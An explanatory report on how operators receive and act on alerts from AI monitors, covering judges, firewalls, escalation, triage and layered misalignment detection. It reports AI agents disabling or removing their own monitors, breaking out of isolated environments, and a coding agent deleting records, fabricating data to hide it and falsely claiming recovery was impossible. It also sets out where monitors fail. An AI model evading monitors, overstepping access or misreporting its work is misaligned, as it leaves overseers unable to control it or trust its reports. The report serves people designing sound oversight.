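# Responding to AI monitoring alerts: who receives them, how decisions are reversed, and when work returns to people

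## What an AI monitoring alert is and what can be done about it

An AI monitoring alert, or flag, is a notice from an automated monitor that an AI system's decision, action or working session may be wrong or unsafe. The monitor is often another AI model. Its alerts go to the operator, which is the organisation or team that runs the AI system and is responsible for its effects. An alert does not stop or reverse anything by itself. A wrongly refused insurance claim stays refused, and a program that is deleting files keeps deleting them, until a person acts on the alert or a prewritten rule takes effect.

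Operators use automated monitors because people cannot read everything that AI systems now produce. This is especially true of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment where they use tools.

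Some of the human work remains, but it moves to reviewing alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer still has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts.

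### Judges and firewalls

A judge is a model that reads another AI system's output or actions and scores them against a standard. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes this standard as typically a set of criteria or a rubric, which may cover correctness, relevance or how well the output followed instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between scoring one output directly against the criteria and comparing two outputs to pick the better. Monitoring mostly needs direct scoring, since a live decision usually has no alternative to compare it with. The operator sets a threshold, and a score beyond it raises an alert. Tests by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, summarised in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that capable models could judge text at scale but showed systematic biases.

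A firewall is a filter between an AI system and its users, tools or network that can block or flag what passes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one called "auto mode", which the AI developer Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. Its first filter scans what the agent is about to read, such as web pages and files, for planted instructions that might hijack it, and lets suspicious text through with a warning attached. The second evaluates what the agent is about to do and can block the action. For example, it would block an agent from doing what one did in a case from Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base) and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

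The second filter includes a judge, so "judge" and "firewall" describe two functions, scoring commands and blocking them, that one piece of software can perform. Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent might otherwise persuade the judge to approve something dangerous.

### Checking before an action and checking afterwards

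A monitor can prevent an action if it checks it beforehand, but can only report it if it checks afterwards. Watcher, a monitoring product for coding agents from the AI safety company Apollo Research, does both kinds of check, and the company's *Blocking and trailing review* explains which kind suits which danger.

Watcher's check before an action runs pauses the agent, so the fastest tests come first. Fixed rules immediately settle many routine commands. A fast grader then approves whatever looks harmless, and a slower one scores the rest from 1 to 10. The operator sets two thresholds on that scale. Watcher blocks actions that reach the higher threshold and sends those that reach only the lower one to the developer for a decision. Apollo Research uses this check for any single action that could cause irreversible harm, such as a destructive command or the exposure of a password.

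The after-the-fact check grades the session as it grows and never interrupts the agent. It suits faults that no single action reveals, such as a wrong diagnosis or an incorrect claim that work is finished. Its drawback is delay. For example, Watcher's scheduled in-depth review begins only after the session has been quiet for an hour, and only if the slower grader scored at least one action 7 or higher.

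OpenAI at first reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported that by October the company was checking at the end of each agent turn and moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The checks still run alongside the work, so training does not have to wait for every investigation to finish.

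The same choice arises outside software, for example at an invented insurer whose AI system decides 600 claims an hour around the clock, or 14,400 a day. A judge checks every decision. Storm-damage claims account for 100 of the 600 and form a segment, meaning a definable part of the workload, such as one claim type, region, language or customer group. If the judge scores each decision before the letter goes out, the insurer can stop a wrong refusal from reaching the customer, and the few seconds of delay barely affect the insurer. If the judge scores decisions afterwards, every true alert concerns a customer who already has the letter.

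Checking decisions beforehand would not be enough here. Suppose a change in policy wording leads the system to refuse twice as many storm-damage claims as it should. Each refusal may look reasonable to a judge that reads one claim at a time, because the fault shows only across many claims. Chetan Arora of Monash University made the same point about agents, telling The Indian Express that monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination that is visible only across the whole group.

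### True alerts, false alerts and misses

A true positive is an alert about a real problem, and a false positive is an alert about something that was fine. A miss, or false negative, is a real problem that raised no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are about real problems.

Suppose that 200 of the insurer's 14,400 decisions in one day are wrong. The judge raises 400 alerts, of which 160 concern wrong decisions. That gives 160 true positives, 240 false positives and 40 misses, so precision is 160 out of 400, or 40%. Most of the alerts are false even though the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the correct decisions, because correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones.

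Published figures can be misread in the same way. Anthropic reports that auto mode's filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and let through 17% of dangerous actions in a set of only 52 real cases (about nine misses). Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous, so neither figure measures it. At the reported rates, about two thirds of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only about one in six would be if one action in 1,000 were.

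Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. The first stage of Anthropic's filter, a quick yes-or-no test, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. A second stage, which reasons at greater length about the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In auto mode, the agent has to make one more attempt by another route, while at the insurer an employee has to spend time reading a claim file.

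### Approving every action, or answering alerts

People can supervise an AI system by approving each action before it happens, or by letting the system work without asking and stepping in only when a monitor raises an alert.

The best available test suggests that asking people to approve every action catches fewer dangerous commands than an automated filter does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company then had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

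Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may well take more care over systems that matter to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes infrastructure. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it would presumably be worse for someone at the insurer who had to approve 600 claims an hour.

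A person who responds only to alerts has fewer cases and more reason to examine each closely, but sees only what the monitor flags. METR, an AI safety research organisation, described a simple arrangement in which one AI system reviews each action an agent proposes, halts the evaluation if the action looks harmful and sends the case to a human. According to The Indian Express, METR listed several ways this could fail: a harmful action may fall outside the criteria, never reach the monitor or escape detection, or the human reviewer may wrongly clear it. The US standards institute NIST (2026) identifies how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as one of the field's open questions.

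Working systems often mix the two positions. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, on the reasoning that an agent that keeps getting blocked needs a person's attention.

### From detection to restoration

Between the first sign of a fault and the return to normal work lie seven steps, each of which hands something to the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
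|---|---|---|
| Detection | The AI system's decisions, actions and activity records | An alert, with the evidence behind it |
| Delivery | The alert | A responder who has acknowledged it |
| Triage | The alert and its evidence | A judgement on whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it |
| Pause | A serious alert that is real, or that nobody has yet ruled out | A system or segment that takes no further actions |
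| Reversal | The decisions made before the pause | Corrected decisions and, where possible, repaired effects |
| Manual handling | New cases in the affected segment | Decisions made by people |
| Restoration | Evidence that the fault is gone | The AI system back at work, perhaps within narrower limits |

The responder is the named person on duty to receive an alert and act on it. Escalation means passing the alert to someone else because the matter exceeds the responder's authority or expertise, or because a time limit has run out. Most alerts don't go through every step. A false positive ends at triage, and a single wrong claim needs a correction but no pause.

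OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the new response times. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the responding teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. An operator also has to choose a default action, which is whether the system continues or stops if nobody answers an alert in time.

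*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system through which a monitor can order a research job to end. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. With such a system, nearly all the delay so comes before the order to stop, while people and monitors work out whether the alert is real.

Pausing the system does not reverse the decisions it has already made. If the insurer took all the time OpenAI's timetable allows, an hour would pass between the first concern about storm-damage claims and the pause, and 100 more of those decisions would go out. Someone would have to find them, along with any earlier ones with the same fault, and decide each again. Finding them can be the expensive part. OpenAI has been searching 50 petabytes of data to establish how far its agents had gone into other organisations' systems, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day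 according to The Indian Express, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity.

Meanwhile, 100 new storm-damage claims arrive every hour. Under manual handling, people decide these claims, and the AI system is either switched off for them or limited to drafting. The other 500 claims an hour proceed as before. Restoring the AI system then takes more than restarting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control.

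### A steady queue and a rare emergency

Alerts create two kinds of work. The first is a queue of ordinary errors. The insurer's 400 alerts a day arrive at a fairly even rate, and most are false or concern one customer and a modest sum. They can wait a few hours, so staff can handle them during office hours as they do other files.

The other is the rare severe event. An update at two o'clock on a Sunday morning might cause the system to refuse every storm-damage claim, and by nine it would have refused 700. That requires someone on call whom the monitor can page, which means sending an urgent notification that the person must acknowledge at any hour. Events of this kind have already occurred with AI agents. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In September a model in training at OpenAI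 got onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to the company's account in NDTV Profit, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a responder was looking at the evidence three minutes later.

OpenAI divides its automated investigators along similar lines. Its security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, and can alert a responder. Its alignment investigators examine behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger. This arrangement covers OpenAI's internal work. For outside customers, NDTV Profit reports, OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, though business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. A company in the insurer's position would have to assign someone of its own to respond to alerts.

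The two forms can also be hard to distinguish. Thirty alerts about storm-damage claims in an hour might be thirty separate items for Monday's queue or the first sign that the whole segment has failed, and someone has to be in a position to tell which.

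## Delivering an alert to someone who has to act on it

An alert can arrive at a company without reaching anyone whose job is to deal with it. It may go to a shared mailbox, a chat channel with forty members or a screen that staff look at when they have time. Each person who sees it can reasonably assume that a colleague is handling it, or that it is a routine message that nobody handles. Preventing this requires a channel the operator has subscribed to, a named responder who acknowledges the alert, a time limit, a second person who takes over when it runs out, and a record of the outcome.

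### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had 89 minutes' warning of a software fault that then cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to Knight's order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

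In late July Knight put new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A change in 2005 had disabled the count that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. Any order carrying the switch would therefore make the eighth server send new orders over and over.

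The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of employees as the router processed some customers' pre-market orders. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

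Once trading began, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and about 4 million trades. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large volume of shares was building up in an internal account. But their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit, so they had to know the limit already to realise that Knight had passed it. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

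The emails arrived in time to prevent the loss, but nobody who received them was required to read them. The people who saw the screen were senior enough to stop the router but had no instructions on when to do so. The SEC concluded that feeding the emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events of that day, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

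The emails alone may not have been enough. A responder who opened one at 8:05 would have read an error about a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, and only someone who knew the router well could have worked out that one server was running old code. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### From a channel to a recorded outcome

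The insurer from the previous section faces a similar problem when an update at 2 a.m. on a Sunday causes its AI system to refuse every storm-damage claim. Suppose the judge detects the pattern within minutes and raises an alert.

Someone at the insurer first has to connect the judge to a channel for delivering alerts. Otherwise the alerts exist only in the judge's own records. The insurer also needs a rule that sends severe alerts to a paging service and the rest to the ordinary inbox.

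The page then has to go to a named responder. If it goes to the whole claims team at two in the morning, everyone is asleep and nobody in particular is expected to answer. The rota has to name one person for each hour. That person needs access to the claim files and the authority to switch off the AI system for storm damage, because without that authority they can only wake someone else.

Some products check whether a responder is available before they send anything. Amigo's *Monitoring and Alerting* describes how the company's AI agents handle phone calls, including calls from patients. When a monitor flags a live call as needing a person, the platform looks for an available operator, who can listen in and take over. If none is available, it logs the event, makes the agent more cautious and marks the call for later review. That may be adequate for a caller annoyed about waiting times, but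 a patient whose symptoms are getting worse needs someone during the call, which requires having enough people on duty.

Acknowledgement is the responder's confirmation that they have received the alert and taken it on. Without it, nobody can tell a responder who is already working on the problem from one whose phone is switched off. This uncertainty can be large. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined 1,654 radiology reports on discharged patients at an Australian emergency department, from a month before the hospital introduced an electronic system. It found a documented acknowledgement for 70.6% of them. Doctors may well have read many of the other 487, but the records did not show it.

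The time limit for that confirmation should depend on how quickly the harm grows. At the insurer, ten minutes of waiting means about 17 more wrong refusals, which staff can correct later. At Knight, the losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute limit after the market opened would have cost about $100 million. The same limit would have been adequate for the emails that began at 8:01. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a workshop held by the standards institute NIST raised the concern that AI agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. In such cases the operator needs an automatic stop, and the people on call deal with what comes after it.

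When the time limit runs out, the alert should pass automatically to a second person. If each responder misses one page in ten, for unrelated reasons, a chain of two people misses one in 100 and a chain of three misses one in 1,000. But the reasons are often related. One phone network failure or out-of-date rota can stop the alert from reaching anyone in the chain, so it helps if the second person can be reached by a different route. Each extra person also adds delay. With three people and ten minutes each, half an hour could pass before the default action takes effect, and the insurer would have refused another 50 claims in that time.

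Evidence from medicine supports this kind of escalation. A systematic review, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, describes a randomised trial in which software searched patients' records for overdue follow-up. The researchers emailed the clinician, then telephoned, and then informed the clinical director. Patients received follow-up and diagnosis sooner. The benefit was still reduced because some clinicians did not respond, which is why the trial needed its later steps.

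Finally, the responder records whether the alert was real, what they did about it and who is handling anything that remains. If the insurer's responder switches off the AI system at 2:20 and goes back to bed without recording it, the Monday staff will find a growing pile of undecided claims and no explanation. Without recorded outcomes, the insurer also cannot calculate the precision of its judge or notice that several incidents have a common cause. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. According to the SEC, the firm corrected that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

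### Acknowledging an alert does not resolve it

It is a mistake to treat an alert as finished once someone has opened it, as many alerting tools do. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) shows why. The study followed every critical imaging alert at the outpatient clinic of a US veterans' hospital in Houston and at five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists had marked these images as abnormal and in need of action, and the electronic records system showed each alert to the clinician who had ordered the test.

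The researchers checked after two weeks whether anyone had opened each alert. They then looked in the patient's records for a response, such as a further test, a referral or a call to the patient. If they found none, they called the clinician to ask whether any action had gone unrecorded. An alert counted as lacking timely follow-up if nobody had acted on it within four weeks.

Out of 123,638 imaging tests, 1,196 produced alerts. Clinicians left 217 of these (18.1%) unopened, and 92 (7.7%) had no timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was lacking for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. So in about 71 of the 92 cases without timely follow-up, someone had opened the alert.

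About nine in ten of the unopened alerts still led to timely follow-up, because clinicians can learn of a result in other ways. The researchers examined 74 alerts that trainee doctors had left unopened but that had a documented response. The trainee had responded in 34 of these cases and another clinician in the other 40. Counting acknowledgements would therefore have missed most of the failures and raised concern about many patients who were receiving proper care.

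The design of the alert window may have contributed. An alert disappeared once a clinician opened it, so a doctor who opened one between appointments, intending to order a scan later, would have lost the reminder. Unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks. A safer design would keep each alert on somebody's list until they record what they have done.

The researchers telephoned the clinicians about the 92 cases of missed results and encouraged them to act. A week later, half of the clinicians had done so. Within nine months of the tests, 26 of the 92 cases had led to a new diagnosis, 11 of them cancer.

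These rates come from clinicians in 2007 and 2008, many of whom received hundreds of test results a week, so we can learn little from the exact figures about people who respond to AI alerts. But those people probably also read some alerts without acting on them. At the insurer, a responder could acknowledge the page at 2:04, which would stop the escalation, and then leave the claims until morning. One remedy is to start a second time limit at the acknowledgement and pass the alert on if the responder has not recorded a decision before it expires.

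### When two people receive the same alert

In the Houston study, alerts sent to two people had worse results than alerts sent to one. They had about twice the odds of remaining unopened (odds ratio 2.02) and of lacking timely follow-up (1.99).

An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups. If 6 in 100 alerts with one recipient fail, the odds of failure are 6 to 94. Doubling those odds gives 12 to 94, or about 11 failures in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the follow-up result ran from 1.06 to 3.48, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a large one.

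The researchers' scoring favoured alerts with two recipients, which makes the result more striking. They counted an alert as opened if either person opened it, and as followed up if either person acted, so two people who each behaved as they would have alone should have done at least as well as one. Singh and colleagues suggest that responsibility was less clear with two recipients. The regular doctor may have assumed that the clinician who ordered the test would follow it up, while that clinician may have assumed that the regular doctor would. Seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said, unprompted, that the follow-up was somebody else's responsibility.

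However, the study was observational. The system sent a second alert to the patient's regular doctor only when someone else, such as a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, had ordered the test. These patients were already moving between clinicians and could have received worse follow-up even if the system had alerted only one person. A trainee might have left for another department by the time the result came in, and a specialist might have seen the patient only once. The statistical model adjusted for some other differences, such as the type of scan, but it could not separate the effect of the second alert from the effect of having someone other than the regular doctor order the test.

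A rough calculation suggests that these circumstances played a part. Suppose a sole recipient neglects 6% of alerts and both members of a pair neglect 11%. If the two people's lapses are independent, each must neglect about 33%, since 0.33 × 0.33 is about 0.11. Divided responsibility alone would then have to make each clinician more than five times as likely to neglect an alert. An effect that large is possible, but it seems more likely that some of the difference came from the patients and clinicians involved. A trial that sent the second copy at random would settle the question.

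An operator can send an alert to one person, and to a second only if the first does not respond. This provides a backup and makes it clear who is responsible, but the second person hears of the problem later. If the danger is too urgent for that delay, the operator can page both at once, provided the rota already shows which of them is in charge. Colleagues who only need to know about the alert can receive a copy marked "for information".

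### Alerts from a vendor to its customer

Responsibility can also be divided between companies. Many operators use AI models from an outside supplier, which may detect a problem in the operator's system first. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains what happens when its monitor flags an agent that a customer runs through the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The monitor looks for agents that may be misinterpreting their instructions with serious consequences, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting things.

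To receive these alerts, the customer has to subscribe to them separately for each project. OpenAI then sends an automatic message to a server of the customer's choosing. What else happens depends on how the customer's software makes its requests:

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with one of three methods that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Yes | Yes |
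| Responses API, without any of those methods | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | Not with this system, though other safety checks apply | No |

For requests in the middle row, OpenAI can detect a problem, but the agent continues until the customer stops it. Subscribing to the alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. A customer who has not subscribed gets no alert, so the monitor's finding has no effect on the agent.

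The message contains an alert ID but no details of the problem. This presumably keeps sensitive information out of the message, but the customer's software has to retrieve the alert using the ID and a key with the right permission. The alert has a field for the reason, which may be empty, including for customers whose agreement prevents OpenAI from retaining their data. Any reason given is only a general category. The responder has to find the affected work in the customer's own records and use them to judge what the agent did. A customer without these records may know only that something in a project looked wrong.

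"Acknowledge" has another meaning here. The customer's server acknowledges OpenAI's message automatically, before retrieving the alert and before anyone has seen it. A log of successful acknowledgements shows only that the two computers are communicating. If the server then forwards each alert to a group mailbox, the customer is in much the same position as Knight Capital.

Someone also needs to respond when OpenAI stops a request, because the agent may have completed a harmful action before OpenAI blocked the next one. One field in the alert shows whether OpenAI has paused the request, but "true" confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, not that the agent has stopped. OpenAI advises customers to halt further actions in the affected conversation, preserve their records and have the person responsible for the task check what the agent has already changed. It also warns that its alerts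 are not a complete audit history, so customers must keep their own record of outcomes.

An insurer that built its claims system on this API would therefore have to supply nearly every step after the first message. Participants in the NIST workshop saw a need to settle such arrangements in advance. They called for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners (MeriTalk) and for stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendor obligations (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

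### When a monitor goes quiet

A monitor may also stop raising alerts. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had silenced or removed monitoring during internal coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*).

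A responder who receives nothing from a monitor can't tell whether it has stopped working or has nothing to report. The operator therefore needs an alert that goes off when the monitor is silent for too long. How easy this is to set up depends on how often the monitor normally sends something.

The insurer's judge raises 400 alerts a day, or about 17 an hour. If they arrived independently and at a steady rate, the chance of an hour without any would be e^−16.7, or about one in 17 million. Real alerts come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, but an hour of silence would still justify paging someone. Silence is much less informative for a monitor of rare disasters, because one that averages an alert a month raises none on about 97% of days even when it is working.

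The usual remedy is for the monitor to signal at fixed intervals that it is running, and for a separate system to page the responder when a signal fails to arrive. This catches a monitor that has crashed, but a monitor can keep sending its signal after someone has disconnected its alerts. To check for that, the insurer could regularly submit an invented claim with an obviously wrong decision and confirm that the alert reaches a responder.

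Neither check covers software that started without a monitor, because there was never a signal that could stop. The operator has to compare a list of every running AI system with a list of the systems whose monitors are reporting. Any system that appears only on the first list is unmonitored. Like the signals, the comparison has to run somewhere the monitored agents cannot change.

Official US guidance includes similar precautions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. They recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*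 adds that operators should prevent agents from accessing monitoring processes and logs, and confirm that the monitors work before restarting an agent after an incident.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires part of this chain, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. In insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a system that decides storm-damage claims would probably not count as high-risk.

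Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the whole system with a stop button or something similar.

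Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them.

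These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. It calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Organisations should assign responsibility for using these mechanisms and make sure people understand that responsibility. The framework also calls for post-release monitoring plans to include appeal and override, incident response and recovery.

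Under both documents, somebody must be able to stop the system and must know that this is their job. The AI Act is more specific about the authority and training that person needs and about the power to reverse a single decision, while the framework is more specific about what should prompt a shutdown. Neither sets a deadline for answering an alert or requires a second responder, so operators have to decide on both themselves.

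Knight Capital's experience suggests that a legal duty can leave the practical problem unsolved. A rule already required brokers like Knight to have suitable risk controls and supervisory procedures, which the chief executive had to certify every year. Knight's compliance department reviewed the controls and judged them sufficient. According to the SEC, that review largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator preparing for Article 26 could make the same mistake by naming an overseer for every AI system without testing whether a page at 2 a.m. on a Sunday wakes that person.

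## Judging whether an alert is real and how serious it is

After acknowledging a page, a responder has to triage the alert, often with only a few minutes and part of the evidence. If they dismiss a real alert, the harm continues, probably with nobody else looking. If they act on a false one, they interrupt work that was going well and may take the next page less seriously.

### What the responder needs to see

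Suppose the insurer's responder wakes at 2:03 a.m. to the message "Anomaly in claims system, confidence 0.87". The responder can't tell from this which claims are affected, what is wrong with them or whether the system is still sending letters, and would have to open claim files to find out.

A more useful message would state that the AI system has refused all five storm-damage claims since an update at 2:00, although it normally refuses one in five. It would add that the system is still sending letters and that other claim types look normal. It would link to the five files and mention anything the judge could not check, such as photographs. It would also list what the responder has authority to do, so that someone who has just woken up does not have to look for the instructions.

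The normal refusal rate is especially useful because it lets the responder work out whether the pattern could be chance. If the claims are unrelated, the probability that the system refuses five particular claims in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But the insurer receives 2,400 storm-damage claims a day, so a run of at least five refusals would begin by chance about four times a week. By 2:06 the system would have refused ten in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 14 years. Waiting three minutes would therefore make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the system would refuse five more claims in that time. The responder should still open a few of the files, since real claims can be related. For example, ten customers on one flooded street might all lack flood cover, and the refusals would be correct.

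Records that the AI system did not write are better evidence of what happened than the system's own account. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated 4,000 user records to cover up the damage. When the user asked whether he could get the data back, the agent wrongly said no. A responder who relied on that answer would have treated a repairable loss as permanent, but checking the backups would have shown that the data could be recovered.

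Huang also argues that oversight often works at the wrong level. A user may approve 47 separate, plausible operations without approving their combined result. An alert about an agent should therefore show what the whole sequence has changed so far, as well as the step that triggered the monitor.

### Severity and the four possible outcomes

Severity depends on how quickly the harm grows, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. It is best kept separate from the probability that the alert is real, because a combined score can be the same for an almost certain trivial fault and an unlikely disaster, which need different responses.

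To decide whether to act, the responder weighs how likely the alert is to be real against how serious it would be. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm per hour if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost per hour of acting. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose it costs the insurer an extra $10 to have a person decide a storm-damage claim, and $200 to put right a wrong refusal. At 100 claims an hour, *C* is $1,000 and *H* is $20,000, so the responder should act without waiting to be sure if the alert is more than 5% likely to be real.

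The responder has four options. They can dismiss the alert, preferably with a reason that someone can check later. They can keep watching the system, but without a time limit and a condition for acting, this becomes an unrecorded dismissal. They can escalate to someone with more authority or knowledge, for example if the refusals might follow from a legal change to the policy wording. Or they can act themselves, by correcting a decision or stopping part of the system.

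Automated systems can assign a provisional severity before a person reviews an alert. OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents did so within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, according to AiNews. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity and went to human reviewers. It adds that many of these came from deliberate tests and that no conversation reached the highest level. The worst behaviour may not have occurred, or the monitor may have failed to detect it.

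### OpenAI's layers of automated triage

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system in which four automated layers come before the human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deception or unauthorised action. The early layers examine many cases using little computing power, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

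| Layer | What it examines | What it filters out |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Most activity that shows no sign of a problem |
| 1: model reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Activity that looks harmless in context |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Cases with an innocent explanation |
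| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and earlier incidents | Cases that do not need a person's urgent attention |
| Human response | The evidence and the affected systems | The remaining false alarms |

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag.

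Two kinds of work go straight to the model reviewer without being screened by the probes: reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Because the probes don't screen this work, they can't keep a case from reaching the reviewer.

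In the later layers, for example, an agent might try to log in to an unfamiliar server during a security test. The model reviewer reads the attempt and the reasoning behind it. The investigating agent finds out whether the test called for a break-in, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Layer 3 then compares what the agent wrote with the network logs, which show whether the connection left the test environment. OpenAI uses this comparison for sensitive work, including evaluations, training and internal Codex use. For other work, the investigating agent in layer 2 can alert a person directly.

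Each layer can only remove cases, so adding layers reduces the false alarms people see but cannot recover a real case that an earlier layer dropped. If four layers each pass on 95% of the real cases they receive, people see about 81 out of 100 and receive no alert about the other 19. The random 5% sample recovers very few of these. If the probes miss five cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 23%. The sample is mainly useful for discovering, over time, that the probes consistently miss a certain kind of case.

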